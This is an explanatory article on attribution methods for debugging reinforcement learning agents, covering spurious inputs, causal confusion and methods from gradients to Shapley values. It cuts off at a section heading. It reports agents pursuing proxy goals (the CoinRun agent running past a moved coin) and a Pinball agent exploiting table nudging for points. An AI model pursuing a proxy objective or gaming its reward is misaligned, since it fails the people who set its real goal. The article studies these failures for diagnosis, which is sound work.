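# Using local attributions to debug reinforcement learning agents: wrong actions, and right actions taken for the wrong reasons

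## What it means to act rightly for the wrong reason

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions, using a numerical reward to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Engineers have used it to build systems that play video games, steer robots and, more recently, operate software using language models. These systems usually store what they have learned in large neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a network's weights. A local attribution is one attempt to recover those reasons by scoring how much each part of the system's input influenced a particular decision. Developers can use these scores to find out why a system did something wrong, or to check that a system that does everything right relies on inputs that will remain reliable when conditions change.

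### Agents, values and attributions

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the system that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each step the agent receives a state, which may be a few frames of a game, a list of features such as speed and position, or some text. It picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

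Three further quantities describe how good a situation or an action is. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines them formally. The state value V(s) is the expected total future reward from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

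For example, suppose a cart comes to a fork with a target on the left or right, and earns a reward of 1 for turning towards the target and 0 for turning away. If a half-trained policy turns towards the target with probability 0.8, the state value is 0.8. Turning towards the target has an action value of 1 and an advantage of +0.2, while turning away has an action value of 0 and an advantage of −0.8. The average advantage, weighted by how often the policy takes each turn, is zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0), and Murphy notes that this holds for every policy. In practice, a neural network estimates these values, and its estimates can be wrong.

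*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 90 works that explain single actions, 54 of which score the importance of state features. The most common form is the saliency map, a heat map laid over an image. Some methods measure influence on the policy, others on the action value, the state value or the advantage. The choice of output affects the result, because the inputs that raise the estimated value of a state are not always those that lead the agent to choose a particular action.

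### Four combinations of action and basis

An arrow beside the cart's road points to the target's side in 99% of training runs. A policy could learn to look at either the target or the arrow, and in both cases the cart may turn the right way or the wrong way.

| | The policy used the target | The policy used the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| The cart turns towards the target | Right action, right basis | Right action, wrong basis: the arrow happened to agree with the target |
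| The cart turns away from the target | Wrong action, right basis: the policy responded badly to the relevant input | Wrong action, wrong basis: the arrow pointed the wrong way |

The reward differs between the rows of this table but is the same within each row. A task score can therefore reveal wrong actions but not the reasons for them, and it cannot distinguish right actions taken for the right reasons from those taken for the wrong ones. The score is even less informative in a long game, because an agent can make a poor move and recover.

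In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) used the same four combinations for an image classifier that labels people as men or women. A human annotator judged from a heat map of each decision whether the highlighted area was a reasonable basis for it. In one example the label was right but the heat map centered on a bicycle. In another the heat map centered on a man's beard but the label was wrong. The researchers thought this second fault, which needs a different repair, might reflect a shortage of similar training images. When they retrained the classifier with corrected heat maps, choosing images with unreasonable maps improved its attention more than choosing misclassified images did, and using both kinds worked best. Checking accuracy alone would evidently have missed some of the useful images, because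 their labels were correct.

The worry goes back to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar problem in an image classifier that recognized horses largely by a source tag, a line of text on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

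### Setting the arrow at random

On the training road, a policy that reads only the arrow succeeds in 99% of runs, and a policy that reads only the target succeeds in 100%. That gap is easy to miss, because the arrow policy has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of making no mistake in a test of 100 runs. The sounder policy can also score lower. A policy that reads the target but misjudges its side in 2% of runs would score 98%, so a developer who chose by score would prefer the arrow policy.

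Suppose next that a tester sets the arrow at random before each run and changes nothing else. The arrow policy falls to 50%, and the target policy stays at 100%. Ten runs are now enough to tell them apart, because the arrow policy has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing all ten without an error. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) points out that an agent may also fail in an altered environment because the alteration made the task harder. The target policy's unchanged score shows that this did not happen here.

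What the tester has done is an intervention: deliberately setting one part of the environment to a chosen value while the rest follows its own rules. In the notation of causal inference, setting the arrow to the left is do(arrow = left). If the target is on each side equally often, the contrast looks like this:

- P(target on the left | arrow points left) = 0.99 in training
- P(target on the left | do(arrow = left)) = 0.5

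The arrow is good evidence about the target, but moving the arrow does not move the target. An input is spurious if it correlates with the right action in training, but changing it alone would not change which action is right. This definition concerns the task, so the arrow would be spurious even if no policy had ever used it.

Whether a particular policy depends on the arrow is a separate question, but we can also answer it by intervening, changing only the arrow and seeing whether the action changes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a factor if its output would have been the same whatever value that factor had taken. The target policy is invariant to the arrow in this sense, but the arrow policy is not.

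### Reading the wrong input and pursuing the wrong goal

Causal confusion occurs when an agent learns a policy that relies on something correlated with the right action instead of on the action's cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it in systems that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. In the paper's example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the whole scene, including the dashboard, can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on, but it drives badly on the road. An identical network with the dashboard masked out learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

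The sign that an agent is acting rightly for the wrong reason is that it behaves worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a result from earlier work on simulated driving, in which one policy saw the car's past positions and another did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out expert actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 units against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions. A developer who chose between them by perplexity would have picked the worse driver.

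An agent that learned from the rewards of its own driving would probably not come to rely on the brake light. If it braked only when the light was already on, it would never start braking, and it would earn less reward. Its own driving would not correct a reliance on the arrow beside the road, because nothing the cart does affects how often the arrow and the target agree. Learning by trial and error breaks only the correlations that the agent's own actions can disturb. Gajcin and Dusparic accordingly treat causal confusion in reinforcement learning as a product of correlations throughout the agent's own experience.

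The problem still occurs in systems newer than those in which researchers first described it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the training recordings for packing a fast food order, two burgers always lay on the table at the start, and the operator packed one of them first. The models learned to treat the sight of a single burger as the cue for the next step. In a variation where packing the burger was the correct first step, they skipped it and went for the fries. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) notes that some researchers prefer to explain such failures by the shift in conditions that a policy's own actions cause. Under either explanation, the paper calls these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning"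 and says that nobody has shown that the many separate fixes carry over from one case to another.

Goal misgeneralization is a different kind of failure, although it often has a similar origin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. If the agent got stuck or died instead, that would be a capability failure.

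The CoinRun agent handled the obstacles properly but went to the wrong place, whereas the confused driver failed to brake when it should have and had no rival destination. The distinction is not always this clear. In a maze experiment by the same group, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. The agents could be described as mistakenly going by color instead of shape, or as having learned the goal of reaching yellow things. For a single turn at a fork, the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

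It can be hard to identify which wrong goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues made CoinRun's end wall permeable, and the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates state value, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to favor the wall. An attribution map for the critic highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin, so it reflected the critic fairly accurately but was a poor guide to where the agent was heading.

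An agent's score after a change to the environment also needs a comparison. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Both scores were this high because most of the coins were on the agents' way.

Varying the training levels helps, though no fixed amount of variety is known to be enough. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20%. In a maze, however, agents kept using location as a proxy until the reward could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

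*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a proxy and those that do not. In nearly all of its training set-ups, agents earned high returns on the non-distinguishing levels, including agents that pursued the proxy when the two goals conflicted. The moved coin remains the standard illustration. CoinRun's reward was correct throughout, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is itself a poor stand-in for the intended one.

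### Which inputs did the agent use, and which should it have used?

To judge that an agent took the right action for the wrong reason, we need to know which inputs it used and which it should have used. Experiments on the agent can, at least in principle, show which inputs it used, but which it should have used depends on the task. If the arrow were a traffic sign that the cart had to obey, the arrow policy would be the sound one, even though its attributions would not change.

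Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst of each problem to decide whether a dependence is spurious. The answer can vary from state to state within one task. Gajcin and Dusparic use the example of a system that assigns urgent care to patients. The system should disregard arm pain when it is a side effect of a heart attack, but should take it into account when treating someone with an injured arm.

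In the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, an agent playing Atari Pinball moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball set off the switch again and again. Heat maps showed that the agent ignored the flippers. This seems to describe accurately what the agent used, since it didn't need the flippers, but whether it should have used them depends on what its developers wanted. Nudging is a rational way to score in the Atari game, but on a real table it would soon bring a tilt penalty.

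Some recent methods build assumptions about what matters for the task into the measurement. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) divides a robot's camera image into the robot's own arm and gripper, the objects and surroundings that matter for the instruction, and a remainder that ought to be irrelevant. It then measures how much of the policy's sensitivity falls on the remainder. The result is only as reliable as the division, which is based on what an ideal expert would need to see.

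Someone may misjudge the task, or the attribution may misrepresent the network. Researchers therefore also test the attribution's fidelity, meaning how well it reflects what the agent computed. A plausible heat map rules out neither error. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Pong agent whose heat maps looked sensible even though the agent was following its opponent's paddle.

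## How the influence of each input on one action is measured

Two heat maps can look alike even though their values come from different calculations. Nearly all the methods estimate how much the agent's output would change if part of its input were different. They vary in which input change they consider and which output they measure, and either choice can make two maps of the same decision differ.

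Saulières sorts saliency maps for agents by whether they come from gradients, perturbations or an attention mechanism, which is a part of the network that weights regions of the image. Developers usually have to build an attention mechanism into the agent before training it, so explaining an existing agent requires gradients or perturbations.

### Gradients

In an agent that estimates action values, the simplest attribution is the gradient of Q(s,a) with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the estimate rises as that pixel gets brighter. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, obtain it by treating the network as a straight-line function close to the current state s₀:

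Q(s,a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s at s₀

If a pixel's entry in w is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the estimate by about 0.005. One backward pass through the network gives the entries for all pixels, so gradient maps take little compute.

A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes in pixel brightness, but game frames don't change that way. When a ball moves, one block of pixels goes dark and another lights up. The gradient may point instead to a faint speckle across the whole screen, which no frame of the game contains. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) argues that a step in the gradient's direction tends to produce an unrealistic image, so the change it describes may have no physical meaning.

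A gradient can also miss an input's influence because it measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose an agent's output rises as a warning light brightens, but levels off at half brightness. When the light is fully on, the gradient is zero, although switching the light off would change the output greatly.

### Blurring part of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues therefore chose a change that a person can picture, which is to blur one small region and see what happens. Their agents received one grayscale frame of 80 × 80 pixels at a time. To score the location (i,j) in a frame I, the method goes through four steps:

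1. Blur the whole frame with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 3 pixels) to get a second image, A.
2. Make a mask M, a smooth bump that is highest at (i,j) and fades with distance (standard deviation 5 pixels).
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel: Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M. The result is blurred around (i,j) and sharp everywhere else.
4. Run the network on I and on Φ, and compare the outputs.

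The score is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

S(i,j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ)‖²

Here π stands for the logits, the raw numbers (one per action) that the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. If the logits for three actions go from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the score is ½ × 1² = 0.5. Repeating the steps at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurred frames, and the program then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the screen. A map for the critic is made the same way, with ½(V − V′)² as the score.

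Blurring a region is better than painting it gray. A gray square removes information, but it also adds a color and four edges, and the network may react to those. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain.

The formula also discards which action's logit changed and in which direction. If the logits had gone from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0), the score would again have been 0.5, although the change would have been in a different action and in the opposite direction. Adding 1 to all three logits gives a score of 1.5, even though the probabilities don't change. A bright patch on such a map therefore means that the network's outputs are sensitive to that region, not that the region favored the action the agent took.

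### Hiding patches and objects, and passing relevance backward

Occlusion is the oldest and simplest perturbation method. A program slides a single-color square across the frame and records how far the value of the chosen action falls at each position (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*). The score is specific to one action and shows whether covering a region raises or lowers that action's value, but the square creates the artificial edges that blurring was meant to avoid.

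Iyer and colleagues hide whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints it over with the background color to make a new state s′, and computes

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)

A positive w marks an object that raises the estimated value of the action, and a negative w marks one that lowers it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the resulting map shades particular objects, while the gradient map shows only a vague region. People still found the maps hard to read. When Iyer and colleagues asked 40 participants whether a set of maps came from the video clip they had just watched, the participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

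Another way to measure an object's influence is to change one of its properties instead of deleting it. In a strategy game, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) changed one property at a time, turning a friendly unit into an enemy, turning a big unit into a small one, or altering a unit's health by 30%. The resulting map can show that the agent responds to which side a tank is on, whereas deleting the tank shows only that the agent responds to it.

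Layer-wise relevance propagation changes nothing in the input. It starts with the network's output and shares it out backward, layer by layer, until every pixel has a portion. If R_j is the relevance of a neuron j, each neuron i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution q_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) × R_j

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. A neuron with relevance 6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2, so the total is preserved. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method to produce their Pinball heat maps. Like gradients, it requires access to the network's internals. The rule most often used for Atari agents counts only positive contributions, so its maps leave out inputs that weighed against the output.

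Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer relevance propagation because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. They added up the relevance on each type of object over 50 frames of Breakout. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the bricks' color, the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores collapsed at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recoloring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group. Two gradient methods and a perturbation method also showed the heavy reliance on bricks, so the choice of method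 made little difference to this coarse result, averaged over many frames. This agreement is weaker evidence that the fine detail in a single map is reliable.

### Choosing which output to explain

An agent has several outputs that an attribution could explain, whereas an image classifier has one obvious choice, its label. A small example shows how much the attribution maps for an agent's outputs can differ.

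Suppose a driving agent estimates the value of steering left at 10 and steering right at 9. Hiding the score display lowers these values to 6 and 5, perhaps because a high score usually means the game is going well. Hiding a car on the right instead changes them to 9 and 10. Suppose also that the agent chooses by softmax, so that the example has a policy and a state value. An action's probability is then proportional to exp(Q), where Q is its estimated value.

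| Output | Original frame | Score hidden | Car hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values (left, right) | 10, 9 | 6, 5 | 9, 10 |
| Value of steering left | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| State value | 9.73 | 5.73 | 9.73 |
| Advantage of steering left | +0.27 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| Probability of steering left | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In a map based on the value of steering left, the score display would appear four times as important as the car (a drop of 4 against a drop of 1). A state-value map would show the display and omit the car. But hiding the display doesn't change the choice, while hiding the car reverses it. The advantage or the probability is therefore the better measure for explaining why the agent steered left, and the state value is better for explaining why it expected such a high return.

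Real agents show the same split. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wang, Schaul and colleagues built a network with separate streams for the state value and the advantages, and drew a gradient map for each while the network played the racing game Enduro. The value stream responded to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream responded strongly when a car was directly in front, but hardly at all when no car was ahead, since the choice of steering then made little difference. The example consists of only two frames, and the separation is only approximate. The network subtracts the plain average of the advantages, so the "value" stream outputs the average of the action values, which differs from V(s) unless the policy chooses all actions equally often.

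The agents of Greydanus and colleagues have an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic. The maps for the two generally highlighted very different regions. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was aiming at it, and the critic's map highlighted it after the shot, when a reward was about to arrive.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Shapley values, a rule for sharing credit among inputs, to explain separately the probability of an action, the expected return and the agent's prediction of that return. An input might make an agent more confident without increasing the return it actually gets.

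A robot's action is often a list of continuous numbers, so there is no single chosen option to score. *STAR* (2026) reduces the action to one number by measuring its length along its own direction, and holds that direction fixed while computing the gradient. For a movement of (3, 4), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the number to explain is 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the two components of the movement. The map shows which pixels would make the robot move further in the direction it is already going. A pixel that would only push the arm sideways gets a score of zero, which seems a serious omission if the mistake is a wrong turn.

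### SARFA: isolating the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a score designed to explain only the chosen action. Its first example is a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. Removing the white queen lowers the value of all White's moves by roughly the same amount, so earlier methods mark it as important even though it plays no part in the trap. Removing the black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. SARFA is meant to give both pieces low scores.

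Call the chosen action â, the original state s and the perturbed state s′. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the action values into probabilities with a softmax, P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σ_a exp Q(s,a), and find the drop in the chosen action's probability, Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â).
2. Leave out the chosen action and do the same for the others: P_rem(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_a′≠â exp Q(s,a′). Measure how much this distribution has changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ_a≠â P_rem(s′,a) ln [P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a)].
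3. Convert D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and it approaches 0 as they are reshuffled.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

A harmonic mean is low if either value is low. In the driving example, the score display has Δp = 0, so S = 0. The car has Δp = 0.46, and K = 1 because there is only one other action, so S = 0.63. Huber and colleagues looked for this effect in Atari games. None of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the in-game score, while all the other methods they tested regularly did.

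The second ingredient, K, is more debatable. By design, it makes SARFA give less credit to an input that matters because it changes the value of an alternative action. Suppose three actions have values 10, 9 and 9. Hiding one input lowers the chosen action to 9, which gives Δp = 0.24, K = 1 and S = 0.39. Hiding another raises only the second action, to 10.5, which gives almost the same Δp, K = 0.82 and S = 0.38. The discount is tiny here, though it can be larger when there are many actions. It is not obvious that there should be any discount, because without the second input the agent would have preferred a different action, so that input helps explain why it chose this action over that one. The pawn on c6 is likewise part of the reason for playing b6 instead of b4.

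The score also depends on the units of reward. Suppose two actions have values of 10 and 9, and hiding an input halves the gap between them. The chosen action's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.62, so Δp is 0.11. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the values become 100 and 90, and halving the gap lowers the probability by less than 0.01. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action would behave identically in both cases, but its SARFA maps would differ.

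To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the move, and a piece counted as important if a majority marked it. SARFA's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well its scores rank the important pieces above the rest, was 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each board. SARFA did better than the scores of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues, and its harmonic mean did better than either of the mean's components alone.

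They also gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles in an average of 78 seconds with no map, and 72.4% in 67 seconds with SARFA maps. A map that highlights the wrong pieces can evidently be worse than no map, since accuracy fell to 40.8% with maps based on the score of Greydanus and colleagues and to 24.6% with maps based on that of Iyer and colleagues. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but this contradicts its table.

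Both studies measure agreement with people or usefulness to them, and Huber and colleagues point out that neither tests fidelity. In a puzzle with one correct move, a strong program and a strong player probably depend on the same pieces, so a map that matches the experts' choices is reassuring. Such a match would be a poor test for an agent that finds the right move for the wrong reason, because an accurate map of that agent should differ from the experts' choices. Both studies also used Stockfish 10, a chess engine that searches through possible moves and rates positions with hand-made rules, rather than a trained agent. SARFA can handle Stockfish because it needs only action values, not gradients, which are unavailable for such a program. Puri and colleagues also show maps for a trained agent, Leela Zero, but only as illustrations.

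Perturbing a position by removing pieces cannot show that an empty square mattered. It can also create illegal positions, so the program never removes a king. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each piece separately ignores how the pieces depend on one another.

### VisionMask: training a network to draw the map

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that perturbing small regions one at a time misses their joint effect. When the agent sees only the regions that a perturbation map rates highly, it often takes a different action. Their method, VisionMask, trains a second network to find a set of regions that is enough to produce the original action.

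The second network, which has an architecture developed for dividing images into objects, receives a frame and outputs one mask per possible action. Each mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each position on the screen. The program uses it to make two versions of the frame, where r is the replacement value, in other words what goes in place of the hidden pixels:

- the regions the mask selects: s × m + r × (1 − m)
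- everything else: s × (1 − m) + r × m

The agent processes both versions with its weights fixed. Training then adjusts the mask network towards four aims. First, the agent should choose the action it originally took when given the selection for that action. Second, it should be less likely to choose that action when given the selections for other actions. Third, it should be equally likely to choose any action when given only what the mask left out. Fourth, each mask should cover a small area, because otherwise the mask network could meet the other aims by selecting the whole frame.

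Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros., three Atari games, a driving simulator and the 3D game VizDoom. When shown only the regions VisionMask selected, the agents chose their original action in 87.8% to 99.6% of test frames. The range was 16.9% to 92.7% with the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 16.9% to 97.6% with SARFA maps.

These figures favor VisionMask because it is trained to do almost exactly what they measure, while the perturbation methods were built to rank regions, not to produce cut-outs. Explainer, an earlier method that also trains a mask network, reached 84.2% to 97.6%, so most of VisionMask's advantage seems to come from training for the task. The results are closer on the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the probability of the chosen action (lower scores are better). In Enduro, VisionMask scored 32.9 and SARFA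 33.3, although their accuracies were 98.7% and 27.9%. In Super Mario Bros., a method that uses random masks scored better than VisionMask (18.9 against 20.4).

The same design can score considerably better or worse depending on the value that replaces the hidden regions, and the better value can depend on the test. In Super Mario Bros., background color scored 67.5 and black scored 51.7 on the insertion test, which adds pixels in order of importance (higher is better). On the deletion test, where lower is better, black scored 16.8 and background color scored 20.4.

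In Zuo and colleagues' study, over 89% of the 63 participants found VisionMask's maps helpful. They saw no other method's maps and gave only yes-or-no opinions, so the result doesn't show that they understood the agent better or that another method would have done worse. A more basic concern is that a trained mask may not show the regions the agent relied on when it received the complete frame. The mask network receives the whole frame and learns to select whatever regions produce the right action, which doesn't guarantee that the agent used the same ones.

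### Earlier frames, memory and later consequences

All these methods explain an action by the agent's current input, but much of what determines the action may lie elsewhere. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, while their agents also carry a memory from one step to the next. When the ball is blurred, the agent may still remember well where it was a moment ago and which way it was heading, so the ball can look unimportant even though the agent depends on it. Many other agents receive a stack of the last four or so frames, which lets a method take in a little more of the past. However, VisionMask produces only one value per screen position, so it does not show which of the frames mattered.

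In a first attempt to measure memory's influence directly, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They note that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the peak may not be specific to memory. The test also changes the whole vector at once, so it cannot show which past event the agent was using.

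This gap matters for finding spurious inputs because an agent's memory can contain one. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines robot policies that must track how many repetitions of a task they have completed. The human demonstrations ran at a steady pace with almost no idle time, so elapsed time reliably indicated progress, and the policies learned to use it. After an interval in which nothing happened, they overestimated their progress. Time stamps were one source of the error. Another was that idle frames filled slots in the memory, which was enough to cause the error even without time stamps. A heat map over the current camera image would show neither source.

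These methods also do not show when the expected rewards would arrive. An action value of 10 could represent one large reward in the next second or ten small ones over the next minute, and a map of that value looks the same either way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri and Russo, 2025) trains a model to predict the expected outcome at each future step after a given action. The model covers actions the agent rejected as well as the one it took, so a developer can compare their expected outcomes. The predictions do not include scores for the inputs, so finding out which part of the frame they depend on would still take an attribution.

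## Sharing credit between correlated inputs: Shapley values

Most perturbation methods change one part of the input at a time. This works poorly when two inputs carry the same information, because the agent may be able to rely on either one when the other changes. The problem is common with spurious inputs, which usually agree with an input that does matter.

Suppose the cart turns left if either the target or the arrow is on the left, and otherwise turns right. When both are on the left, flipping only one of them doesn't change the turn, so each input scores zero, even though flipping both would reverse the turn. The Shapley value avoids this by measuring an input's effect in combination with every possible set of the other inputs.

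### How the Shapley value divides credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two parties can pass a bill, but no party can pass one alone. If all three support a bill, it still passes when any one of them is removed. Shapley's method instead adds the parties in a random order and credits the one that secures the majority, which is always the second to join. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit, including the one with two seats.

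To explain an agent, we treat its inputs as the players and an output, such as the probability of an action, as the payoff. Let v(C) be the output when the agent knows only the inputs in the set C. If there are n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set C that does not contain i. The last bracket is the change in output when i joins C, and the fraction before it is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. With two inputs, the formula averages the effect of adding i when the other input is unknown and the effect of adding it when the other input is already known.

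Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between the output when the agent knows everything and the output when it knows nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always make the same difference get the same credit.
- **Linearity:** if an agent follows one of two policies at random, an input's credit is the average of its credits under the two policies, weighted by how often the agent follows each.
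- **Nullity:** an input that never changes v gets no credit.

Beechey and colleagues add that nullity follows from the other three axioms, but this seems mistaken. Dividing the total equally among all inputs would satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity while giving credit to inputs that make no difference.

The axioms do not specify how to calculate v. A policy needs a complete state to act on, so we have to decide what to substitute for the inputs treated as unknown.

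### Two rules for replacing an input

The marginal rule keeps the known inputs and draws the others from all the states the agent visits, regardless of whether they fit the known ones. The conditional rule draws them only from states that share the known inputs. If s_C stands for the known inputs, S for a random state the agent visits and S_rest for that state's values of the remaining inputs, then

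- marginal: v(C) = E[ π(a | s_C, S_rest) ]
- conditional: v(C) = E[ π(a | S) given that S_C = s_C ]

This example uses the policy that reads only the arrow, in a state where the target and the arrow are both on the left. The output to explain is the probability of turning left. As before, the target is on each side equally often, and the arrow agrees with it 99% of the time.

| What the agent knows | v under the marginal rule | v under the conditional rule |
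|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the target | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Only the arrow | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when the agent knows just the target. The marginal rule then draws an arrow from all runs, and half of those arrows point left. The conditional rule draws one from runs with the target on the left, where 99% of arrows point left. The credits are:

- marginal, arrow: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
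- marginal, target: ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- conditional, arrow: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.99)] = 0.255
- conditional, target: ½ [(0.99 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.245

The credits add up to 0.5 under either rule, as efficiency requires, but the conditional rule gives almost half of the credit to the target, which the policy never reads. This doesn't violate nullity, because learning where the target is raises v from 0.5 to 0.99. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) works through an example with the same structure. In that example, if the two inputs agree with probability p, the unused one gets a credit of ½(p − ½) when both inputs have the value 1.

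The same calculation for the cart's other policies shows how much this matters for debugging.

| Policy | Marginal credit (arrow, target) | Conditional credit (arrow, target) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the arrow | 0.5, 0 | 0.255, 0.245 |
| Turns left if either is on the left | 0.2475, 0.2475 | 0.2475, 0.2475 |
| Reads only the target | 0, 0.5 | 0.245, 0.255 |

The marginal rule clearly separates the three policies, while the conditional rule makes them look nearly the same. For a policy that reads only one of the inputs, the gap between the two conditional credits is 1 − p, here 0.01. This gap shrinks as the correlation gets stronger, which is also when the problem is hardest to detect from the task score. The conditional rule separates the policies better in the rare states where the arrow and the target disagree, but in those states the arrow policy has already turned the cart the wrong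 way. For example, if the arrow points left and the target is on the right, the policy's left turn gives the arrow a credit of 0.745 and the target −0.245.

### Impossible states or credit for unused inputs

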